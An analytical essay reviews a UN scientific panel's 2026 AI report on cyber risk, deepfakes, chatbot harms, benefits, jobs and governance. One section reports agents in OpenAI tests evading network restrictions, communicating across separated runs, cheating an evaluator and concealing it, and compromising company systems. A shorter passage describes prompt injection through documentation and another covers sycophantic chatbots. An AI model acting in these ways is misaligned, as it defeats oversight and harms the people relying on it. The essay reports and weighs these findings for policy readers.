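The Panel cites both field data and laboratory tests of AI's cybersecurity capabilities. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, after it began using advanced models to search for flaws, it fixed 423. Models also found weaknesses in other widely used software that human reviewers had missed for decades. CyberGym, a laboratory benchmark, tests whether AI agents can reproduce known weaknesses in real software. The best models succeeded in 83.1% of its 1,507 tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

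The Mozilla figures are evidence of a benefit, because they count flaws that the company repaired. We can also infer a danger from them, since attackers with the same model could find and exploit the same flaws. The inference is reasonable, and developers evidently took it seriously, because they limited access to these models to selected organisations. The members also write that criminals have used AI to assist in cyberattacks. One of their sources is an account of an espionage campaign by Anthropic, which sells such models and is best placed to observe their misuse.

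AI systems can be targets too. In tests by Liu and colleagues (2025), attackers hid instructions in material that coding agents read, such as documentation. In the worst result, they got widely used agents to run malicious commands in 84% of attempts.

The Panel is less certain about biological and chemical weapons in the hands of non-state actors. It says studies show that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that researchers poorly understand the extent of the risk. Open models add to the problem in both fields because once a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are published, the developer cannot withdraw them or stop others from removing the safeguards.

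### Deepfakes and the shared reality

The Panel distinguishes three ways AI-generated content can damage public debate. "Epistemic erosion" is a gradual decline in people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a dishonest person gains because deepfakes exist, as when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as fake. "Synthetic consensus" is mass-produced content that makes an opinion look popular when it isn't.

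The field evidence is mostly individual cases. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In the United States, callers used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary. The Panel also describes Romania's annulled presidential election, but the disputed evidence it reports there is mainly about how often a platform showed users one candidate's content. That involves recommendation algorithms and coordinated campaigns more than deepfakes.

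In laboratory experiments, further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions to the model increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. One model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Between 15% and 40% of the claims by optimised models were probably misinformation, yet these claims were as persuasive as true ones. The effects would probably be smaller in real campaigns, where people can ignore a chatbot, hear the other side or forget the conversation before election day.

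There is evidence that AI poses a real danger to people's shared sense of reality, but not that this shared sense has measurably declined. The Panel sometimes claims more than the evidence supports, for example that AI-generated deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections. In its final chapter, the Panel is more cautious and says the link between individual conversations and effects on society is poorly understood.

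Even so, the members say the most urgent shift required is from moderating content to governing "system architecture". They mean that governments should look at how platforms target and amplify messages, not only at individual posts. Ressa called this the report's strongest directional claim. The claim is very close to a policy recommendation, which the Panel is not supposed to make.

### Sycophantic chatbots

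A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The Panel traces this to people's preference for answers that agree with them, which training can then reinforce. Sycophancy is most dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, because the chatbot may confirm paranoid or suicidal thoughts.

The evidence here is more varied and includes experiments on how sycophancy affects users, clinical articles on delusions, and lawsuits by bereaved families. The Panel reports that at least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and that studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. It also describes US Senate testimony by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. She said a companion chatbot had drawn him into an intense fantasy relationship and did not direct him to help when he disclosed severe distress.

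Lawsuits and testimony can reveal conversations that companies would otherwise keep private, but they contain allegations rather than findings. The deaths are documented, but it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot caused them, since many people who use one in a crisis were already unwell. The Panel usually signals this difference with words such as "linked" and "allege". Estimating how often chatbots cause serious harm would require data from companies on how vulnerable users fare over time.

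### Harm to children

The report's most direct evidence is of sexual abuse, and almost all of it comes from the field. UNICEF and its partners estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The Panel adds that offenders can adapt open models to produce such material.

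It also discusses AI toys that talk to young children. These may collect private data, expose children to inappropriate conversations or displace the human contact that early development depends on. The members present these as concerns because the research is at an early stage. They want legal incentives for companies to build safer systems rather than a complete ban on minors using generative AI, because a ban would also block useful educational and medical applications and would not protect adults.

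### Surveillance and environmental costs

The Panel finds that AI allows governments and businesses to monitor whole populations, because software can analyse far more footage and personal data than human staff could. Its sources are mainly legal scholarship, UN human rights reports and a study of how computer-vision research contributes to surveillance. These are better evidence of what the technology makes possible than of how many people it affects. The most concrete harm appears in the reference list, where the Panel cites the American Civil Liberties Union for at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States, nearly all of Black people, after police relied on facial recognition.

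The environmental section relies on estimates and measurements from outside the laboratory. AI's growth increases electricity and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and demand for critical minerals. The Panel gives no overall figure for any of these and lists the environment among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Ressa explained at the launch that companies have no common reporting standard, so researchers cannot compare their energy and water use. More efficient chips might not solve these environmental problems, because cheaper computing could lead people to use more of it.

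### Catastrophic harm in the report and at the launch

The report contains the word "catastrophic" only twice. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and gives examples that include novices using AI for cyberattacks or biotechnology. In the chapter on agents, the Panel calls for arrangements that keep society from deploying systems with "a potential for catastrophic harm". It gives no probability or date for a catastrophe and doesn't mention human extinction.

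Bengio stayed fairly close to this text. In the United Nations (2026) press release, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. This is a limited claim, since the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a disaster is likely. He also told UN News (2026) that the world lacks the right national and international tools for governing AI, a claim the report supports.

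Ressa went further in the same press release, describing the risks "to our species" as too high and predicting that humanity would fail to realise AI's gains on its present path. The report doesn't make the first claim, and on the second it says only that the benefits depend on good governance. In a joint message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the co-chairs also wrote that competition is leading the world into "grossly underestimated" risks, and that AI is becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". The report says, more mildly, that the concentration of AI "could enable authoritarian capture".

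Ressa told reporters that the report was the minimum that all the members agreed on. Anything stronger is therefore the co-chairs' own judgment, and governments should not read a warning about human survival as a finding by 40 experts. The co-chairs may still be right, and scientists often speak more freely than a committee writes.

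## What did it find about AI's benefits, and does it weigh them fairly against the risks?

The Panel finds that AI helps most when it has a well-defined task and the people around it can act on the result. Its members call AI's potential benefits "enormous" in their preliminary report, but add that gains depend on local skills, data, infrastructure and institutions. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, similarly said in a press release (United Nations, 2026) that benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

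Where mistakes are dangerous, the Panel considers AI systems built for one task easier to govern than general-purpose systems such as chatbots. For example, a regulator can test a diagnostic tool against known diagnoses, but nobody can test a chatbot on every medical question a patient might ask. The Panel thinks general-purpose systems suit healthcare paperwork better than diagnosis. Patients already use them more widely than that, since about one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness.

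The distinction is less clear in office work. The Panel cites experiments in which generative AI made people faster or better at writing, coding and consulting. These experiments used general-purpose tools for well-defined tasks, so the benefits may depend more on having a narrow task than on using a narrow system.

### Health, food and science

The Panel's best example comes from India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The Panel writes that the screening and an existing care network, which made sure patients received follow-up treatment, together saved thousands of people from blindness. Without the network, patients would have received a diagnosis but no treatment.

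It is hard to tell from the number of people screened how many kept their sight because of AI, since doctors would have diagnosed some of them anyway. The Panel doesn't compare these patients with a similar group screened without AI. The evidence on breast cancer is stronger because it includes a randomised trial that compared AI-supported screening with the standard method.

The language an AI tool works in also matters. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found that similar support in English improved outcomes. The Rwandan result is weaker evidence of a benefit, because health workers may like a tool that doesn't help their patients.

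Another of the Panel's examples of local adaptation is less convincing. The Panel says an AI assistant in a national health app was 93% accurate in first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a foreign system. Its source is a magazine article about an assistant built on GigaChat, a language model from Sberbank, the Russian bank that employs Panel member Andrei Neznamov. The figures may be right, but an article about a test is much weaker evidence than a clinical trial.

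In agriculture, AI systems combine weather, soil, crop and price data to forecast shortages, and monitoring platforms already track food security in more than 90 countries. Aid agencies can then send cash or food before a harvest fails. In 12 countries, households that received this early help ate more varied and more frequent meals, and fewer skipped meals or sold possessions to get by. However, much of this benefit probably comes from the cash and food. AI's contribution is only the added benefit of an earlier or more accurate warning, which the Panel doesn't estimate.

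The scientific examples are impressive, but the executive summary overstates one of them. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures, and over three million researchers use them. In some settings, AI has cut the work of screening published studies by about 60%. The Panel also claims in the executive summary that automated chemistry laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster, but the body of the report says that they produced over ten times as much data. A laboratory can collect ten times as many measurements without finding useful materials ten times as fast.

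### The Turkish school experiment

The Panel's most instructive evidence on education is a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring system that gave hints and led them through problems step by step, and some without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the chatbot did 48% better in practice and those with the guided tutor did 127% better.

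When the researchers then assessed what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse. The Panel calls this an "illusion of competence" because the students had completed exercises without acquiring the skill. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered the chatbot a success.

The Panel says the guided tutor "reduced the negative effects", which is a more modest result than the 127% suggests. It means the tutor harmed learning less, not that its users learned more than students without AI. The Turkish experiment is mainly a warning about design. But the Panel cites another randomised trial, by Kestin and colleagues (2025), in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class, so a well-designed tutor can improve learning.

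Professionals may also lose skills after working with AI. The Panel's references include an observational study of whether this happens to doctors who perform colonoscopies. If it does, a hospital could see better results while the software is running and worse ones when it fails.

Teachers need preparation as well as software. As of 2024, about a third of teachers reported using AI, and around 40% had received training in it. The most common reason teachers gave for not using it was a lack of knowledge and skills. In a European survey, 74% of secondary students expected AI to matter in their careers, but only 44% thought their teachers were prepared. A quarter of the world's population is offline, so many schools cannot yet use AI tools.

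### Why economic forecasts differ tenfold

The members write that forecasts of AI's economic effects "span an order of magnitude". At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71% over ten years. The investment bank Goldman Sachs projected in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. GDP also rises when companies invest more, but this difference between the measures probably explains only part of the gap.

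The Panel also cites a far more extreme scenario, in which AI eventually automates all work. Output rises about tenfold, wages fall sharply, and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. This is an exploration of what full automation would mean, not a prediction.

Much of the disagreement concerns how companies will use AI. Suppose AI makes half of an employee's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. She will finish in 55% of the time, so her output can rise by about 80%. Economists who expect many such bottlenecks will forecast modest growth, even from very capable systems, while those who expect companies to reorganise their work around AI, or to invent new products with it, will forecast more.

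Companies need time to reorganise for a new technology. Factories had electricity for decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for this pattern, in which companies spend money on training, data and new processes before their output grows. Weak effects from AI today therefore don't rule out large ones later, but they don't show that large effects are coming either, since a technology that never raises productivity much would look the same at this stage.

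The Panel uses a 2026 survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters as a reference point among these estimates. Its main text gives the median forecast for AI's contribution to American productivity as about 1.2% a year by 2030, or up to 2% if AI advances rapidly. A footnote describes the same figure as total productivity growth, which would include growth from other causes. The Panel doesn't reconcile the two descriptions. If the footnote is right, we can't tell from the figure how much of that growth the forecasters expected from AI.

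### Young American workers and Danish data

The evidence on jobs seems contradictory. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a company has 100 employees in an exposed occupation, ten of them aged 22 to 25. If the number of young employees falls by 15%, the company loses one or two jobs, and it may hire an experienced worker instead. Total employment would barely change, but graduates would find it harder to get a first job. Wages could also stay the same for everyone who keeps a job.

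The Panel offers another explanation, that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. This is possible, since Denmark and the United States have different rules and training systems, and employers may respond to AI differently. But the two studies covered different groups, so they cannot show that institutions made the difference. To test this, researchers would need to compare workers of the same age and occupation in both countries, using the same method. The American decline could also have causes besides AI, such as companies hiring less after a period of rapid growth.

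The Panel is more cautious in its final chapter, where it says current research allows no clear conclusion about AI and jobs. It also warns against "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do, particularly when they publicly attribute layoffs to AI.

About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, which is some reassurance about the total number of jobs. But new jobs may come too late for people who lose their old ones, or may pay less.

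For most governments, the more serious limitation is that the evidence concentrates on rich countries, large firms and formal employment. The Panel warns that policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. In Latin America, the workers most exposed to generative AI are mainly urban, educated and formally employed, so AI's early effects there, good or bad, may not reach many poorer workers.

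### Who builds AI, and whose languages it leaves out

The Panel's evidence on concentration is among the clearest in the report. The table gives the Panel's main figures for 2025. The percentages for models are calculated from the Panel's counts.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |

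Computing power is more concentrated than model development, at least by these measures. Chinese institutions produced a third of the notable models with 15% of the computing power. Neither measure is exact, because governments and companies may not disclose all their clusters, and which models count as notable is a matter of judgment. However, these errors are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

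Companies produced 91% of the notable models, so they make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and who gets access. The supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and NVIDIA designs the ones most used for AI. Each has at least 80% of its world market. The Panel warns that such companies can charge high prices, and that countries that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital.

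People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 more languages already have the social and digital foundations needed for inclusion. This suggests that the obstacle for many languages is lack of investment more than lack of data.

Poor language support can be dangerous. Tigrinya has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned its word for smallpox into "syphilis", and patients have been told that they had received intravenous "insecticides" when the word should have been "antibiotics". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A safety test in English therefore can't show that a model is safe in Tigrinya.

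### Why access differs from control

The "AI divide" often means the gap between those who have AI and those who don't. The Panel adds a second gap, between countries that can influence how AI develops and countries that can only use what others build. A ministry with excellent access to a foreign chatbot may still be unable to inspect it, adapt it to local law or stop the company from withdrawing it.

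*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in the month before the Panel published its report, the US Department of Commerce compelled Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Users got them back after 18 days. A hospital outside the US that had built its records system on one of these models would have had no say in the decision to disable it or to restore it.

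Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a country more control because it can keep sensitive data at home and the developer cannot revoke its access. Being unable to revoke access also means the developer cannot stop misuse. The Panel describes this trade-off without choosing a side.

It also lists what countries need besides models: computing infrastructure, trained people and officials who understand the technology. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The Panel thinks developing advanced AI now takes so much money, energy and talent that countries may have to pool their resources.

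### Would a global AI fund entrench concentration?

The Panel says that financing from many contributors, including the Global Fund on AI proposed by the Secretary-General, "may help" pay for this, but it gives no details. In its otherwise very favourable *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), Fudan University asks how the fund would raise money and operate.

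McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the fund could make the problem worse, because poor countries would need computing power, models and expertise, which the large technology companies control. If those companies contributed to the fund in kind, countries would build their public services on the companies' products and become more dependent on them. Even a domestic data centre might run on NVIDIA chips, American cloud software and OpenAI models. He thinks the UN wrongly treats spreading AI quickly and reducing the power of its largest suppliers as the same goal.

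McNeil exaggerates the Panel's role by calling the fund its "proposed response", since others proposed it and the Panel gives it half a sentence. But he is right about the tension, and other passages support him better. The Panel suggests that preferential access to companies' models and credits for computing power could help local developers. It also says that wider access would open "new markets for suppliers". A start-up that builds on free credits may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

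Whether a fund would entrench concentration depends on what it buys. Vouchers for American chatbots probably would. Money for Tigrinya datasets, regional testing laboratories or engineers who can adapt open-weight models would leave countries with resources of their own. A publicly owned data centre falls in between, because its owner could choose which models to run but would still depend on NVIDIA for new chips. Without a fund, most poor countries would probably use foreign AI anyway, with less bargaining power and less money for local alternatives. McNeil's argument is therefore a good reason to limit contributions in kind, but it only weakly supports having no fund.

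The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, makes a more radical criticism in its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel*. It accuses the Panel of being afraid of the word "ownership". The group thinks the real divide is between AI's owners and everyone else, wherever they live, and that the fund would hide this by treating the problem as one between states.

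That is somewhat unfair, since the Panel reports the private sector's share of models and lists "who owns the stack" among the questions that need more study. The foundation is right, though, that the Panel asks who will capture AI's economic gains but doesn't answer. Neither critic can reasonably expect the Panel to recommend redistribution, because its mandate rules out policy advice. The Panel could still review the research on competition law, public computing or taxes on AI profits, as it did for other governance instruments.

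### How much space do benefits and risks get?

Governments asked the Panel to assess opportunities as well as risks. Its members define a "balanced" analysis as one that evaluates evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". They say they focus on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and they do not promise to give the two equal space.

The table shows how the 31 pages of findings are divided by subject. Each section of the second and third chapters, including its boxes and figures, is counted under one main subject, and page counts are rounded to the nearest half page.

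| Main subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Present harms to people, rights and public debate | 9 |
| Capabilities, testing and governance | 9 |
| Benefits and the conditions for them | 4½ |
| Concentration, languages and the AI divide | 3½ |
| AI agents, security and the environment | 3½ |
| The economy | 1½ |

By this count, present harms get about twice as much space as benefits. Only one of the eight general findings and one of the seven domains are mainly about benefits. The count is rough because many sections discuss both benefits and harms. For instance, the section on agents mentions faster scientific research, and the one on personal autonomy reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term.

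The Panel's report has no separate section on catastrophic risk. Its passages on losing control of AI and on the use of AI for weapons that could kill many people would together fill one or two pages.

### Does the Panel put catastrophic risk first?

Tucker and colleagues argue that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives "much thinner treatment" to the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They want the Panel to explain how it ranked its topics, though they don't question those members' integrity.

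The criticism is largely correct about frontier AI. The Panel opens both chapters of findings with the most capable models, and it says that general-purpose systems are its main topic. The criticism is much weaker on catastrophic risk. In the executive summary, the Panel first describes present harms in about 125 words, then possible future dangers in about 145. In the chapters of findings, it gives far more space to present harms and inequality than to catastrophe.

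Tucker and colleagues have a better case on older systems that make decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses loans. The Panel covers discrimination by these systems in a few sentences and leaves most of the detail to its references. Such systems may affect more people today than AI agents do, and governments already have experience regulating them.

Order also matters, because busy readers may not get beyond the first pages. On the report's web page, the Panel highlights a "central warning" about safeguards but makes no equivalent statement about benefits. At the launch, Maria Ressa praised AI's potential in science, education, healthcare and agriculture, but her three "headlines" were that progress is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed, according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. This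 presentation may do more than the text to give the impression that the report is about catastrophe.

Press coverage differed in emphasis. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, led with catastrophic harm. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* mentioned both benefits and risks in its first sentence.

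### Could the report understate extreme risks or benefits?

The Panel is arguably also too mild about extreme risks. Because its members looked for consensus, a potentially disastrous danger could get little space if only a minority of experts consider it likely. The Panel gives governments a range of estimates for economic growth but none for such dangers. It could usefully have summarized expert disagreement about catastrophic risk without agreeing on a number.

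The Panel's comparison of benefits and harms also has a problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, observes that the Panel mostly illustrates harms with large language models and benefits with other kinds of AI. There are exceptions, such as the language-based health tools in Kenya and wrongful arrests after facial recognition, but the pattern holds, and it makes the benefits and harms hard to weigh against each other. A government deciding whether to allow companion chatbots for teenagers learns little from the success of AlphaFold, because it could ban the chatbots and still welcome AlphaFold.

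Salvaggio also complains that the Panel says almost nothing about the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, or their working conditions. The Panel does list data annotation among the parts of the supply chain that need more research. But these workers bear some of the burden of producing the benefits the report describes, and a fuller account would include them.

The Fudan University article calls the report balanced because the report neither treats AI simply as a threat nor promotes technological optimism. This fairly describes the report's tone. The Panel attaches conditions to nearly every benefit, and most of them are well supported. The Panel does less well at showing how large the benefits are. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the Panel doesn't estimate what this is worth to them. It mentions only briefly that people may underuse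 helpful systems, which can also cause harm, as when a patient goes blind because a clinic adopted screening too late.

The Panel therefore fulfills its mandate on risks better than its mandate on opportunities. Its evidence on benefits is most useful to a government that has already decided to adopt AI and wants to avoid mistakes. A health minister can learn from the Indian example that screening needs follow-up care, but not whether screening would save more people's sight than spending the same money on nurses.

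## Who receives the reports, how often, and what have governments done with them?

Governments receive an annual report from the Panel at the Global Dialogue, up to two briefings a year in the General Assembly, and thematic briefs whenever the members see a need. By early December 2026 the Panel had published one report and two briefs. Its influence on speeches and meetings is easier to trace than its influence on national rules.

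### The reporting calendar

| Date | Event | What it means for the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | General Assembly appoints the members | Three-year terms begin |
| 19 June 2026 | Informal meeting of the General Assembly | Co-Chairs describe the coming report and take questions |
| 1 July 2026 | Launch in New York | Preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Panel presents the report |
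| 21 September 2026 | High-Level Week, New York | First thematic brief, on AI agents |
| 22 November 2026 | Day before an AI safety summit in Barbados | Second thematic brief, on AI capacity |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Next annual report |
| September 2027 | General Assembly's 82nd session opens | Review of the Global Digital Compact during the session; governments may change or end the mandate |
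| 11 February 2029 | Members' terms end | General Assembly must appoint a new Panel if the work is to continue |

The UN General Assembly scheduled the first two Dialogues alongside existing meetings, ITU's AI for Good summit in 2026 and a UN forum on science and technology in 2027. The 2027 date leaves the Panel only about ten months between its first two reports. Later Dialogues will also be yearly and alternate between Geneva and New York, but governments have not set their dates. If the Dialogues stay in roughly the same months, the current members can present reports in 2026, 2027 and 2028 before their terms end.

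Ressa calls governments the Panel's primary audience, but anyone can download the report. At publication, the Panel offered the executive summary in the UN's six official languages and the full text only in English and French. An official who works in Arabic or Spanish therefore had a few pages to read instead of about 50. Governments also used the founding resolution to encourage UN agencies to take the Panel's work into account when helping countries build AI capacity. That may matter more to a small country than the report itself, because an agency such as ITU has staff who can turn a finding into a training course.

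Under the founding resolution, the continuation of the Panel's terms "may be considered and decided upon" at the review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments could renew the mandate unchanged, widen it, narrow it or end it. They could also postpone the decision, since the wording doesn't require one. The resolution doesn't specify what would happen in that case. The Panel has no expiry date, so it would probably continue to exist, but it would have no members after February 2029 unless the General Assembly appointed some. The session for the review runs until September 2028, so governments may have seen one or two more annual reports by the time they decide.

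### Does the preliminary report count as the annual report for 2026?

Bengio said the report was preliminary because the members had lacked time, with less than five months between their appointment and the Geneva Dialogue. The Panel has been inconsistent about whether the report counts as an annual report. In June, Bengio told the General Assembly that the "first annual report" would come in 2027, but on its website the Panel promises its "next annual report" for 2027, which suggests that it has already published one. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Chinese-language dispatch by 王 and 陈 (2026) for Xinhua, China's state news agency, also described the text that the Panel presented in Geneva as its annual report.

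Governments had asked for one report a year and reserved a place for it on the agenda of each Dialogue. The preliminary report filled that place in Geneva, so it is most reasonable to count it as the 2026 report. Calling it preliminary has little legal effect, because governments set no minimum length or content for an annual report, but readers can excuse gaps in a preliminary assessment that they should not excuse in 2027. If it doesn't count as the 2026 report, the current members will probably complete only two annual reports in their three-year term.

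### What governments asked for in June

The Co-Chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the launch. They described the report's structure and how the members had written it, but gave few of its findings. Four groups of countries, 30 individual states and the Holy See spoke in a meeting of almost three hours, according to UN Transcripts. The United States, which had voted against the members' appointment, is not among the speakers in the transcript.

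Governments disagreed most clearly about whether the Panel should make recommendations. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations" for developing countries. China, Kenya and the Philippines also hoped for recommendations. India warned the Panel against "policy prescription", and Switzerland said drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role. Bengio said the Panel would quickly become politicised if it gave policy advice, and that governments should weigh their own values and preferences at the Global Dialogue.

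The bloc's request is surprising because it had joined the consensus on a resolution that rules out prescriptive reports. The most likely explanation is that advice would be more useful to a ministry with no AI specialists than to one with a dozen, which can work out for itself what a finding implies for its own laws.

The table compares some of the requests with what the Panel had published by late November.

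| Request | Who made it | What the Panel has published |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for developing countries | Group of 77 and China, Kenya, Philippines | None; the second brief describes options |
| Equal attention to opportunities | India | Less space for benefits than for harms in the report; a second brief on how countries can benefit |
| Faster updates between annual reports | European Union | Briefs in September and November |
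| Where countries with few resources should concentrate | Algeria | General guidance in the second brief |
| AI's energy use and environmental footprint | Nepal, United Arab Emirates | A short section of the report; no brief |
| Protection of children | Luxembourg, European Union | Sections of the report; no brief |

Other requests concerned countries' ability to check claims about AI themselves. Uganda's delegate said developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. Morocco's delegate pointed out that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Even a short independent summary is an improvement for countries in this position.

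Bengio told delegates at the briefing that the members had already signed off on the July report, so governments' views could only influence later work. Speakers for individual states had three minutes each, and the Co-Chairs left many questions unanswered. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, invited written questions and answers instead, which is probably a better way to handle detailed points about method.

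### The Geneva Dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue. El Salvador had told the General Assembly in June that the Panel's work would have its own session and also feed into the thematic discussions. At the opening, António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said any future agreement must put safety first, especially for children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Baerbock cited an estimate that 99% of deepfake content is sexually suggestive. The Panel's report covers both subjects, but Xinhua doesn't indicate that either speaker was drawing on it.

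The Chinese dispatch calls the report an important reference for the discussions and describes a presentation by Song Haitao, a Panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Song said that the uneven development of infrastructure and frontier models leaves developing countries without enough capacity to assess technology, audit its safety and set standards. He said that AI agents have widened this gap, while open-source AI gives developing countries a way to adapt systems to local needs. He also praised China's work on capacity-building through the UN, a comment more on his own government's policy than on the evidence.

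Many speakers at the first Dialogue called for an inclusive system of global governance. Xinhua attributes that call to the Dialogue itself, but governments had not asked the Dialogue to negotiate a common position. The founding resolution provides only for a summary by the Dialogue's two Co-Chairs. That summary will matter mainly in 2027, when the next Co-Chairs must take it into account as they look for common understandings among governments.

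At the launch, a journalist asked Ressa why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release. She replied that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", according to the United Nations transcript. Her reply raised expectations for the Geneva meeting, but a two-day discussion forum could not create such a body either. Governments would have to negotiate one separately, in the General Assembly or among themselves.

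It is unclear how far the United States took part in Geneva. Neither Xinhua account mentions an American speaker, but neither names a delegate from any other government, so this is only weak evidence that the United States was absent. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) argues that the United States and China grew further apart in that summer's meetings.

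### The first two thematic briefs

The Panel's first two briefs were not about any of the subjects Ressa had suggested in June, which included the environment, child safety, governance instruments, and AI in space, courts and financial markets.

The first brief covers agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. According to the Panel, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

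Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives two interpretations of what went wrong. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The members do not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. They describe safeguards used in aviation, nuclear power and other fields, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options.

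Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel treats the breach mainly as a failure to align a model when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and that this draws attention away from established rules on corporate liability. The Panel does acknowledge the lapses in security, so it doesn't excuse OpenAI. But the criticism has some merit, because the two interpretations call for different responses. Liability rules and security standards would address negligence, while a flaw in training methods would also require new research and outside testing. Most of these measures would be useful under either interpretation, so a government doesn't need to settle the argument before acting.

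The second brief is much closer to what developing countries had requested. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel finds that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. A government can adapt an open language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The Panel considers data the most reusable investment and currently the least funded. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, adds that test questions written with native speakers let a country check how well a system performs in its own languages.

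The Panel also says that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by these routes. This is true of risks from a country's own use of AI. For example, a health ministry that buys a narrow tool for reading eye scans doesn't have to worry that the tool will give a patient dangerous advice about depression. But buying a narrow tool doesn't protect the ministry from a cyberattack by someone else's AI agents. The Panel had noted in its first brief that AI failures can cross national borders.

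### Have governments acted on the findings?

It is too early to judge the Panel by whether governments have based laws or national policies on its report, which would be the strongest evidence of influence. Few legislatures could have drafted and passed one in the five months since July. The nearest national example is *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), an article by a public body, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission. Less than two weeks after the first brief, the commission took up the Panel's warning about agents and discussed its implications for human rights. The brief therefore reached a country that plays little part in building frontier models, but the article does not commit Lebanon's government to anything.

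Political attention to AI has grown. At the General Assembly's High-Level Week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Panel may have contributed a little, since it released its first brief that week, but leaders also had the OpenAI incident and a year of rapid progress to react to.

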